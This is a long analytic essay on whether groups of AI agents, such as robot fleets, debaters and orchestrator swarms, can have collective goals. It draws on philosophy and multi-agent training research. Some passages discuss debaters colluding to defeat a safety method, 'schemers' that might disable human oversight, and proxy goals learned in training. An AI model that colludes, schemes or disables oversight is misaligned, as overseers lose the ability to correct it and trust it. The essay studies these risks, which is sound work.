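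The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the changes in preferences. To show that the idea of an agent is what helps, one would have to compare the model with a statistical model that leaves agents out. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

### Who does the adapting

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result about when a collective agent cannot form, which they number Proposition 16. It applies to a valid one-agent model in which every possible setting of the model corresponds to some change that a researcher could make in the group. The proposition has two conditions:

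1. The one-agent model keeps apart all the different observations on which the members act.
2. Each member's policy is the same in every context.

If both hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent.

Each context for the imaginary single agent results from some change in the group. For any two contexts, the members' policies are the same after both changes, so the members respond to any given observation in the same way. Since the one-agent model treats all these observations as distinct, the single agent must also respond to each of them in the same way in both contexts. The single agent therefore never changes its policy, and it fails the test for non-triviality.

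The first condition rules out merely apparent changes of policy. Suppose each robot slows down on wet streets and stops on icy ones, but the one-agent model records only "bad weather". If ice becomes more common, the fleet will stop more often in bad weather, so it will seem to have changed its policy although no robot has.

As long as the model does not blur observations in this way, members whose policies never respond to changed circumstances cannot form a non-trivial agent, however well they work together. This matters for AI because developers usually train a network and then freeze it, so its internal settings no longer change while people use it. If the robots' policies are frozen too, by Proposition 16 the deployed fleet has no goal of its own in this sense. The same fleet might adapt very well if its developer retrained it, so anyone who holds this view has to decide whether adaptation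 through retraining counts.

Kenton and colleagues face the same choice with single systems. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat is a harder case. It would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, they count the process of training an AI system by reward as an agent, but generally not the frozen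 policy it produces.

If retraining counts, a trained collective does have a goal, which is its training objective. That objective predicts how the fleet would change if its developer retrained it in another city. Likewise, when the environment changes, natural selection favours different colonies, and under Gardner and Grafen's conditions group fitness predicts which ones. This makes the maximand a goal, but the agent that has it is larger than the fleet or the colony, because it includes the developer's training process or many generations of selection.

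If only the deployed collective's own adaptation counts, we can infer much less about its goals from the maximand. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot would probably have learned to follow the coin if researchers had kept training it. But it sought coins only in combination with the training process, so anyone who predicted the trained agent's behaviour by assuming that it sought coins would have been wrong. A deployed fleet could also fail to adapt, or it could adapt towards a proxy goal or towards the maximand. To find out which, researchers would have to change the fleet's circumstances and watch what it does without retraining it.

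The second answer is more useful for predicting what a deployed collective will do next. Kenton and colleagues say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Including that process explains where the behaviour came from, but once the developer stops training, the process no longer corrects the fleet. The training objective then predicts the fleet's behaviour only to the extent that the trained policies still serve it.

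However, a policy can change even when the network is frozen. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, someone repeatedly puts a mouse into the same small maze, and the mouse adjusts its behaviour to what happened in earlier rounds. A group of AI agents that keep notes between jobs can adjust in this way without being retrained. Kenton and colleagues also remark that people are easy to inform of a change because one can simply tell them. The same is true of agents built on language models.

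This limits what Proposition 16 can guarantee. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like it to check a safety method called debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and so became one agent with another aim. Proposition 16 can rule this out only if the debaters' policies are fixed, which may not be true of debaters that remember earlier rounds. Whether their policies count as fixed also depends on how the modeller defines a round. If a round is one debate, notes from earlier debates can change the policy, but if it is the debater's whole period of use, the notes are only further observations and the policy stays fixed.

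### Whether the goal lies in the observer's assumptions

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise choices like this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. They are also sceptical of attempts to infer goals from a system's inner states.

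They argue that adding a detail to a goal always gives a new goal, and that the behaviour seen so far may fit both. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also describe a mouse next to a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it moves. They say that whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also point out that the usual diagrams assume a single agent. With two mice that each have to guess what the other will do, the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

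The people who build these measures accept part of this. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the variable an agent really values, their method will label that variable's causes as the agent's goals. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables gives about a system's goals, and they warn that a low score may only mean that the set leaves out the right variables. Jørgensen and colleagues have a partial answer about groups, since causal games allow for many agents that respond to one another. The calculations can still take a lot of computation, and avoiding some of them is one reason they give for using one-agent models.

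But the observer's choices do not determine whether the predictions succeed. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that countries were agents under all three voting methods, and the assumption made the predictions worse under the random dictator. Someone who models the delivery fleet as wanting deliveries chooses the variables but does not control what the robots do when a street closes. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such measures are not fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate.

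The argument about fine detail is harder to answer. An observer can often tell two goals apart by changing the circumstances. If every parcel so far has arrived before noon, delaying the fleet at the depot will show whether it still delivers in the afternoon. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be those that still predict its behaviour after such changes, while spurious goals fit only the conditions in which it was observed. No available test will separate every pair of goals. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every possible circumstance, then on Dennett's view there is no fact about which of them the fleet has. By the same reasoning, two fleets that would behave alike in every possible circumstance have the same goals, even if one keeps a running total of deliveries that guides its robots and the other contains only rules such as "yield to the heavier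 vehicle".

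## The view that a collective goal needs a state of the group that represents it

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit would not treat two fleets as equivalent just because they behave alike. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they first ask what any agent needs and then argue that companies, governments and churches can have it. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they hold that three conditions are each necessary for agency and together sufficient. An agent must have:

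1. representational states, such as beliefs;
2. motivational states, such as desires or preferences;
3. the capacity to process both and act on them.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies these conditions to AI. List's simplest example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A robot can meet the same conditions with electronic parts and a company can meet them with people, so List describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social. He notes that computer scientists who study collectives of AI agents have mostly looked at how the members interact, and less at whether the collective itself becomes an agent.

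List accepts Dennett's test as evidence. If people can predict a company well by assuming it wants profit, they have good reason to think it meets the three conditions. But for List, the company is an agent because it meets the conditions, and successful prediction is only a sign that it does.

Cooperation is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike may share intentions and bring about a joint result, but List says the agents are still the individual workers. A group can also be an agent when its members disagree deeply about what it should aim at, as long as social scientists still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

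These conditions do not specify what makes a state a belief or a goal. A delivery fleet contains thousands of changing numbers, and most of them may not represent anything.

### What makes a state a goal

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, tries to explain how a physical state can stand for something when nobody interprets it. Written words plausibly get their meaning from the people who use them, but nobody reads the states inside a brain. His account suits machines because it sets consciousness aside and covers states much simpler than human beliefs and desires.

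Shea's answer has two parts. The first is a task function, which is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Training by reward is a form of learning, so delivering parcels could be a task function of a trained fleet. The second is a relation that the system uses between an inner state and the world, such as a correlation. For example, a rat's "place cells" become active when the rat is in particular places, and the rat uses this correlation to find its way to food. For Shea, an inner state represents a condition if such a relation between them helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.

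This covers beliefs and goals alike. Shea separates them by the part that *C* plays in the explanation:

- **Descriptive:** it matters that *C* holds when *R* occurs, and this does not depend on *R* bringing *C* about.
- **Directive:** it matters that *R* brings *C* about.

A directive state would be pointless if *C* already held, whereas a descriptive state is useful because *C* holds or soon will. One state can be both. For example, the motor command that raises a person's arm also triggers balancing movements in the legs before the arm has moved. The command is directive for the arm and descriptive for the leg muscles, which respond as if the arm were already raised.

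By this standard, a running total of deliveries is not a goal, because it only tracks what the robots have done. Suppose the fleet also stores the number 500 and sends out more robots whenever the total is below it. The stored number is then directive, since its role is to bring about 500 deliveries. Shea discusses mechanisms of this kind, which compare two states and act until they match, but does not think a goal requires one. Some philosophers say a system has a goal only if it can detect success and then stop. Shea regards this ability as a further level of sophistication, so on his view a fleet could have a goal without being able to tell whether it had reached it.

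When a robot follows a rule such as "yield to the heavier vehicle", some signal makes it brake, and that signal may represent stopping. This does not mean that the signal represents deliveries, even if braking at junctions leads to more of them.

Shea's account is harder to apply when two outcomes always occurred together in training. The agent that learned to collect a coin from a fixed spot presumably had some state that took it there. In training, this state led the agent both to reach the spot and to get the coin, and either outcome could help explain why the behaviour became stable. Researchers then moved the coin and found out which outcome the agent would keep producing. This is more useful for predicting the agent than knowing which outcome made the behaviour stable, but it may not determine what the state represents on an account that bases content on past outcomes.

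The philosopher Frances Egan objects more broadly that Shea's account has an unrecognised pragmatic element. If content depends partly on what is useful to the people giving the explanation, the observer's choices matter on his view too, as they do on Dennett's. Shea has answered this objection in a reply to his reviewers.

### A judgement that most members reject

List and Pettit discuss a voting puzzle, the discursive dilemma, in which a group has a state that does not match its members' states.

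Suppose that three AI agents decide whether to send a van over a bridge. Let *p* be "the bridge is open" and *q* be "the van's battery will last". The agents agree that the van should go only if both are true, and they vote as follows:

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

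Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts that the bridge is open and that the battery will last, and denies that both are true. A group that has to act on its judgements must resolve this inconsistency. One remedy is to vote only on *p* and *q* and derive the conclusion by logic. The group then accepts "*p* and *q*" and sends the van, although two of its three members think the van should stay.

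With a third premise, *r*, the group can reach a conclusion that no member accepts. If Agent 1 rejects only *p*, Agent 2 only *q* and Agent 3 only *r*, each premise passes by two votes to one. The group therefore accepts "*p* and *q* and *r*", which all three agents reject.

List concludes from formal results of this kind that the members' attitudes taken together can determine the group's attitudes, even though the group's attitude to a question is not a function of the members' attitudes to that same question. The result depends on honest voting. In the table, Agent 2 believes *p* but could keep the van at home by voting against it, because *p* would then lose by two votes to one.

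The puzzle is about judgements, which are closer to beliefs than to goals. To get a goal, the agents have to vote on what to aim at. Suppose *p* is now "the hospital's orders are urgent", *q* is "the other customers can wait", and the agents agree to put the hospital first if both are true. With the same pattern of votes, the fleet concludes that the hospital comes first, although two of its members disagree.

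This is still only a judgement about what the fleet should aim at. It becomes a goal in Shea's sense if and only if it then steers the fleet, for example because the routing software uses the result to reorder the deliveries.

Majority voting on preferences can also fail to give a group a consistent ranking. Suppose one agent ranks speed above safety above cost, a second ranks safety above cost above speed, and a third ranks cost above speed above safety. Two of the three then prefer speed to safety, two prefer safety to cost, and two prefer cost to speed. The resulting ranking is a cycle, so the group needs some other procedure to arrive at a stable aim. List says that the formal results cover desires and preferences as well as beliefs, so the step from judgements to goals is sound as long as the group's procedure controls what the group does.

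### Where a group could keep its goal

In these examples a vote produces the group's state, but most collectives of AI agents do not hold votes. Every member might instead hold a copy of the goal. This case is pressing because developers can run many copies of one model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues calculate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade, then for every copy developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

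If every copy contains a state that directs it towards the fleet's total deliveries, the copies share a goal. Each state steers only one robot, and a robot that left the fleet would keep its goal. Running every robot from one stored model file would not merge these into a single goal, because the file steers nothing until a robot runs it, and each run steers only its own robot. Identical states do not guarantee a shared goal, since robots that each aim to keep their own battery full will compete for the chargers.

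A shared goal can still make a group act as one. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Natalie Gold and the economist Robert Sugden explained collective intentions by team reasoning, in which each member asks "What should we do?" and then does its part of the answer. If the two robots in the depot example each ask where the pair should go, both choose the better depot. Copies of one model are well suited to team reasoning, since each can expect the others to reason the same way from the same information.

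The pair then behaves like a single agent that wants deliveries, so it would count as a collective agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. On the more demanding view, it has only a shared goal. Rupert's *Against Group Cognitive States* makes this point about Gold and Sugden's account. If each player cares about the team's wins and believes that the others do too, those attitudes are all the psychology needed to explain the wins, and the team needs no attitude of its own.

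In a different arrangement, one program, the coordinator, holds the target and sends instructions to robots that neither represent nor share it. Whether the target is a collective goal depends on how the coordinator got it. If the coordinator breaks down and the fleet then pursues whatever target the replacement program happens to have, the goal belonged to the coordinator, and the robots were its tools. Likewise, under Jørgensen and colleagues' random dictator, a country's aim changed with each draw. But if the fleet's own procedures give every new coordinator the same target, the target is a collective goal even though only one part of the fleet stores it, just as a person's goal need not involve every part of the brain.

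The members might also keep the goal outside themselves, in a file or on a message board that all of them can read and change. OpenAI's agents used such a board during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A shared record is a promising place for a group's goal because it can outlast any particular member, but written words get their meaning from their readers. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* sets a strict standard, under which group-level cognition must involve states of the group itself, in addition to those of its members, and the meaning of those states must be original rather than borrowed from someone else's understanding. A note that reads "hospital first" fails this standard if it works only because each agent understands it and adopts the aim. The agents then share a goal, which the note helped to spread.

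Some records can guide a group whose members do not understand them. Suppose the board holds a single number, each robot speeds up or slows down according to that number, and training has tuned these responses so that the fleet reaches a certain level of deliveries. No robot has any information about what the number means. On Shea's account, the number could still represent that level of deliveries because of its effects on the fleet, in which case that level would be a collective goal.

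A stricter view is that only individual persons truly have intentions, because intentions reside in conscious minds. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) attributes this view to the philosopher Velasquez, who holds that groups have intentions only in an "as if" sense. This requirement would also exclude any single AI agent that is not conscious, so the problem it raises is not specific to collectives.

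The last possibility is a joint state that no single member holds, just as no single neuron in Gaudí's brain held the plan of a church. Each robot might store one small preference between two districts, and the balance of these preferences might determine where all the robots go. If training has kept this balance because it steers the fleet towards an outcome, the fleet has a collective goal that nobody could find by inspecting one robot. Honeybee swarms choosing a new nest may be a natural example.

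A pattern across the members is not automatically a state of this kind. Rupert discusses animals that spread themselves over feeding sites roughly in proportion to the food, so that about 80 per cent of them go to a site with 80 per cent of it. Among great tits, each bird divides its own visits in this proportion, so a hundred of them produce the group pattern by simple addition, even though it looks like a group solving a problem. The distribution results from the birds' choices and does not direct them, so it is not a goal.

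### Whether the members' states explain everything

Rupert argues that group mental states in general aren't needed to explain anything. Suppose a new Microsoft employee, Sally, has received a job offer and a key to an office. People might explain this by saying that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. Rupert replies that the members of the hiring committee voted for her, someone sent the letter, and these people communicated with one another. If their thoughts and actions already explain what happened to Sally, adding an intention of Microsoft's is unnecessary. He tentatively concludes that there are no group mental states.

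The cognitive scientists Goldstone and Gureckis object that this reasoning would also rule out individual minds. Neurons can in principle explain everything a person does, so a person's goals would be unnecessary too. Bryce Huebner, who later defended group minds in his book *Macrocognition*, raised a similar objection in 2008. Rupert replies that people have independent evidence that they have mental states, partly from their own experience. He adds that psychology describes patterns that have no natural description in neuroscience, which justifies having both kinds of explanation. But explanations by the members' goals and by the group's goal are both psychological, so he considers one of them redundant.

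In a subtler version of the objection, Huebner argues that parts of a person's mind contain representations with the same content as the person's own mental states, so Rupert's argument would eliminate the person's states in favour of those of the parts. Rupert accepts this, because he thinks that an individual's cognition is the activity of its component mechanisms. But this answer supports the case for collective goals more than he allows, because if a person's goal can consist in the activity of parts, a fleet's goal could consist in the activity of robots. Rupert would ask whether the robots form a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour, as the parts of a mind do. He calls it an open empirical question whether any group has such an architecture.

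List and Pettit reply with the discursive dilemma. The group sends the van because it accepts "*p* and *q*", but most of its members do not accept this, so their opinions on it cannot explain the decision. Rupert can answer that the members' votes on *p* and on *q*, together with the voting rule, completely explain the decision. He is right that the group's judgement is not a further cause besides these.

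Still, the group's judgement explains something that a list of votes does not make plain. Three agents can vote on *p* and *q* in 64 ways. Both premises win in 16 of them, and the van leaves in all 16. Someone who knows the group's judgement can predict this without finding out who voted for what. Someone who asks the agents only whether they accept "*p* and *q*" will predict wrongly in 6 of those 16 cases, where most of the agents reject it. List's own argument for treating group agents as real relies on this kind of usefulness. If social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, they have a provisional reason to believe that firms and states are agents.

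Rupert's objection is strongest against a collective of capable agents built on language models, whose own plans and messages may explain everything the collective does. It is much weaker against a fleet of simple robots that follow fixed rules. If the robots have no goals, their psychology can't make a goal of the fleet redundant, and Rupert's own comparison with neurons suggests that the fleet could have one. He makes a similar allowance for action. People with minds and bodies of their own carry out a company's actions, but he notes that an automated factory might carry them out much as a body carries out a person's.

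### Maximands without goals, and goals without maximands

If a collective goal has to be a directive state of the group, a group can have a maximand without having a collective goal. The clonal aphids that Okasha and Paternotte discuss satisfy Gardner and Grafen's conditions but have no social life, so they have no joint state that could steer them. Training could give the delivery fleet the task function of delivering parcels, but a task function is a fact about what the fleet reliably achieves and why its behaviour has persisted. The robots could perform that function using only braking signals and charging rules.

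A collective goal does not require a maximand either. AI agents from rival companies might form a group in which each member was trained on its own score and is willing to gain at the others' expense. Nothing would have selected this group as a whole, and the theorems about group fitness do not cover groups whose members compete. The agents could still agree to vote on premises and let the results direct their joint work. If they kept to this procedure because they had learned that it worked, its results could be directive states in Shea's sense, and the group would have goals that some or even all of its members reject.

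A collective's goal can also differ from its maximand. Suppose developers train a fleet on total deliveries, and it comes to hold a joint target of empty shelves at the depot, which led to many deliveries throughout training. This target is both a collective goal and a proxy goal. If someone moved the parcels from the shelves into a locked storeroom, the fleet would reach its goal without delivering anything.

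## Does training for a group objective make a collective represent it?

Training might never give a real fleet a joint target such as empty shelves, or any other state that List and Pettit would count as a goal. But according to an old argument, hard enough training must produce one. A fleet that copes with closed streets, new customers and broken robots can hardly have a separate rule for every case, so it must contain a model of the town and something that represents what it is trying to achieve. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead in 1991 that a robot can use the world itself as its model and act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a stronger result than Conant and Ashby's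 theorem, which they think shows very little because even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model".

### A theorem about world models

The theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the environment never change. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

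The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "load at the depot, then reach the hospital", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with

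**|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]**

Suppose a robot that turns into a certain street gets through 90 per cent of the time, and the robot's failure rate is 0.1. If it can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate of that chance is off by at most 0.14. At depth 101, the error is at most 0.045. The result holds however the developer built or trained the agent.

In the proof, a researcher offers the robot bets. Each bet is a goal it can reach in two ways, both of which involve trying the street ten times. If it begins by turning left, it has to get through at most *k* times, and if it begins by turning right, more than *k* times. When *k* is 8, turning left succeeds with probability 0.26 and turning right with probability 0.74, so a perfect agent turns right. When *k* is 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it turns left. The researcher raises *k* from 0, notes that the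 choice switches at 9, and divides by ten to get 0.9. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as agents learned to reach deeper goals.

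### Why this does not give a fleet a goal

The robot in the proof gets its goals from outside, and a researcher can learn about the street only by changing the robot's goal and watching how its choice changes. A fleet trained only on total deliveries has had just one objective, so the theorem does not apply to it. A fleet that takes varied orders from a dispatcher comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but the orders must require several steps. This is because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that it must reach in a single move without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

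A world model is also different from a goal, just as a map is different from a destination. Richens and colleagues note that researchers can often work out any one of the environment, the goal and the agent's policy from the other two. Their theorem recovers the environment from the policy and a known goal. They add that it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Still, a good model can serve any well-defined objective, so a system with such a model may need only a small addition to represent a goal as well.

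The theorem is not about teams, but one can treat a fleet as a single agent whose action is everything its robots do. If every robot sees the whole town and receives the goal, the theorem applies to the fleet's joint policy. It does not limit how the knowledge is divided among the robots. One robot's choices might reveal the probabilities for the northern streets, and another's the probabilities for the southern streets. A researcher who queried both could draw the whole map, even though nothing inside the fleet had combined the two halves. Real robots usually see only their surroundings, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn.

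### When training favours a learned objective

Hubinger and colleagues addressed learned objectives more directly, by asking when training would produce a system that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. They expected this mainly in varied tasks. Training can tune responses in advance, or it can build a system that works out a response on the spot. In their simple model, training has a total effort *P* to spend (unrelated to the probability above) and the system will face *N* situations that each need a different policy. Building a system that can do an amount *x* of searching costs *f*(*x*). Training then favours the *x* that maximizes

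**(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x***

Tuning effort has to be spread across all *N* situations, while the system can use its full search ability in each one. If each unit of search ability takes ten units of training effort, search is worth training once there are more than ten situations. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly.

A preference for simple programs can have the same effect. For a long maze, a list of every turn takes up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training might find the general method even if it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expected large networks and memory to make search more likely. Penalizing slow computation or restricting a system to narrow tasks would work against search. Training usually changes a network in small steps, so it also has to be able to reach search without passing through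 versions that score badly.

A team can meet one of these conditions even if none of its members does. A fleet that works in hundreds of towns has a varied task, but each robot may have a narrow one if the robots divide the work. If the developer runs every robot on the same network, simplicity favours one shared goal over a separate set of tricks for each robot. Hubinger and colleagues had only single systems in mind, though, and offered their conditions as hypotheses.

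Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a broader account in December 2025, which they call the behavioral selection model. It covers any "cognitive pattern" that drives an AI system's choices, whether or not it involves search. The model predicts that training will tend to keep the patterns whose actions do most to get them selected. Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do well:

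- **fitness-seekers**, which want reward or influence for its own sake;
- **schemers**, which want influence because it will help them reach some other long-term goal;
- **kludges**, which pursue a patchwork of proxy goals that happened to score well in training.

All three would behave the same way during training, because each does whatever training selects for, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable human oversight once it had the chance, whereas a kludge would probably not pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

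Varied training may favour some of these patterns over others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Physics of RL* says it formalizes why training in many environments could favour a general pattern such as seeking reward. If what a system learns about getting reward in one environment helps it in the next, its reward-seeking keeps improving, while a trick that works in only one environment does not. The variety in Hubinger and colleagues' condition may therefore make a system more likely to learn an objective, but not necessarily the one the developer intended.

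Systems built on language models may also get goals from sources other than training for a group objective. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026), such a system can be seen as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how it behaves. It learns to simulate characters from text, before any training on a team's results. Anthropic leaves open whether later training adds other goals, and whether the account will still hold as developers do more of that training. Mallen also acknowledges that his model leaves out the effects of reflection, which he thinks might be the main cause of AI motivations. He expects motivations to change after training as AI systems get better at communicating with one another and remembering what they learn. A collective could then acquire a goal that training never selected for.

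### Several objectives behind one score

Suppose the developer counts a delivery whenever a scanner at a customer's door registers a parcel. A fleet that cared about real deliveries would score highly, but so would fleets with quite different learned objectives, or with none.

| What the fleet pursues | Why it scored well in training | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | Only real deliveries set off the scanners | Robots scan the same parcel again and again |
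| A proxy goal, such as short queues at the loading bay | Queues shrank when parcels went out | Robots turn parcels away |
| Each robot's own subtask, such as clearing its district | The districts add up to the total | Nobody helps a district whose robot has broken down |
| No goal, only tuned rules | The rules suited the training towns | Robots follow the same rules in a town where they do not work |

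Training may fail to separate two objectives even when the data contain the information needed to tell them apart. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so the delay shows that the reward is for the light and not the press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. Training selects agents by what they do, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

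Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect proxy goals in particular, which is that they can save a lot of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a robot at a junction cannot see how many parcels the fleet will have delivered by evening, but it can see whether its own hold is empty. Training can spare it the harder calculation by giving it a goal about its own hold. The pressure toward proxy goals is probably stronger in large teams, where one member's actions have less visible effect on the total.

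### Dividing the credit

If every robot receives the same team reward, an idle robot gets as much as one that worked. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which robots deserve the reward. They often combine it with central training and separate execution, in which the training program has access to what all the robots observe and do, but each robot afterwards acts only on what it can observe itself.

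Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists the classical methods on which developers of language-model teams can draw. Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the team's future reward as a sum with one term for each member:

***Q*_total = *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*ₙ**

Each term depends only on what that robot observes and does. After training, every robot picks the action with the highest value of its own term. The method QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible mixing network, but still requires that raising one robot's term never lowers the total. Another method, COMA, compares the reward the team can expect after a robot's actual action with the average for the actions it might have taken instead, with the other robots' actions unchanged.

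In game theory, a member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the team across every order in which the members could join. Suppose robot A alone delivers 10 parcels, robot B alone delivers 20, and together they deliver 50. A adds 10 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 20, and B's is 30.

These methods affect where a representation of the group objective could be. QMIX and COMA both train a network to estimate the whole team's reward, but the developer needs that network only during training and can leave it out of the finished fleet. A robot trained with QMIX keeps a ranking of its own possible actions, which training has tuned so that following it serves the team. The ranking need not represent the team's total reward.

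Measuring contributions does not reveal goals either. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) used a simulated battle of five units against six to test a method that credits coalitions as well as individual agents. Agent 3 formed effective pairs with agents 4 and 5, which concentrated their fire on the same enemy. Agent 1 left the fight when its health was low, and the method gave it a low contribution of 0.552. It may have been saving itself for the team's benefit or may have learned only to retreat when weak, and the score is compatible with both.

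*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures, without needing information about reward, how an agent's actions change its teammates' certainty about what to do and how well their preferences agree. It calls the results "Intended Cooperation Values" but calculates them from the agents' policies. On Dennett's view, these values would be good evidence of intentions, but they don't show whether any agent contains a state that represents the team's goal.

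### Plans inside a trained team

The best-known attempt to look inside a trained team concerns OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and each copy had its own memory. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much of each hero's reward came from the team's average rather than its own results. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI raised this setting during training from 0.3 to 1.0, the value at which all five heroes receive the same reward.

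*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) examined whether a hero that attacked a tower had planned to do so or was just dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. The researchers trained a separate model to predict three things from the hero's hidden state, which serves as its memory: whether its team would win, where it would rank on the team in total resources, and whether it would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. They found evidence that the agents planned subgoals minutes before carrying them out.

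A subgoal that is present minutes in advance is unlikely to be a simple reaction to what the hero sees at that moment. This is evidence that training on a group's results can produce inner plans, but the plans seem to belong to the individual members. The building prediction was about what one hero would help to do, and the researchers read it from that hero's memory. Five heroes on their way to the same tower may share a goal without the group having a goal of its own.

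A plan to destroy a tower also does not show that the hero represents winning. OpenAI gave rewards for destroying buildings too, so the tower could be a goal in itself. The prediction of who would win is even weaker evidence, since a hero could expect to lose without aiming to. In Shea's terms, the prediction may be purely descriptive. To show that a state is directive, researchers would have to change it and see whether the hero goes somewhere else.

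### What Moonshot trained in its Agent Swarm

Zhang calls Agent Swarm the clearest public example of a trained team of language-model agents. The Chinese company Moonshot released it in 2026 as part of its Kimi K2.5 model. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, creates subagents to work on them at the same time and uses their results. According to Kimi's launch announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps.

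In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) trained only the orchestrator, although the training score depended on the swarm's joint result. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training process treated their output as part of the environment. The team chose this design because of credit assignment, since a right or wrong final answer does not show which subagents did their jobs well.

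The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

***r* = λ₁*r*_parallel + λ₂*r*_finish + *r*_perf**

The last term scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since without it the orchestrator tended to do everything alone. This reward also gave it a reason to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The Kimi Team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result was rewarded. They did not want the orchestrator to pursue parallel work as a proxy goal, although removing a reward does not guarantee that a habit it encouraged will disappear.

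They also limited the number of steps, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage plus the orchestrator's own step. If three subagents took 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counted as 20 plus the orchestrator's step. Extra subagents therefore helped only if they shortened the longest piece of work. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its items that were right, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent.

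These results show that the swarm works well, but they are not evidence of a collective goal. Training on the joint result could change only the orchestrator, so any goal it produced would have to start there. The Kimi Team also began with small subagents and later replaced them with larger ones, so whatever the orchestrator had learned had to keep working after every other member had changed. If the orchestrator does represent the aim of a good final answer, the subagents are more like tools serving its goal than members sharing a collective goal.

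Other developers do the reverse, freezing the main model and training the subagents. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes subagents that learn to search for documents this way. In one system, the subagent gets a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly with the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. As before, the reward depends on a joint result, but training changes only one part. The subagent might learn to represent the correct answer, or just the kind of document that this main model uses well.

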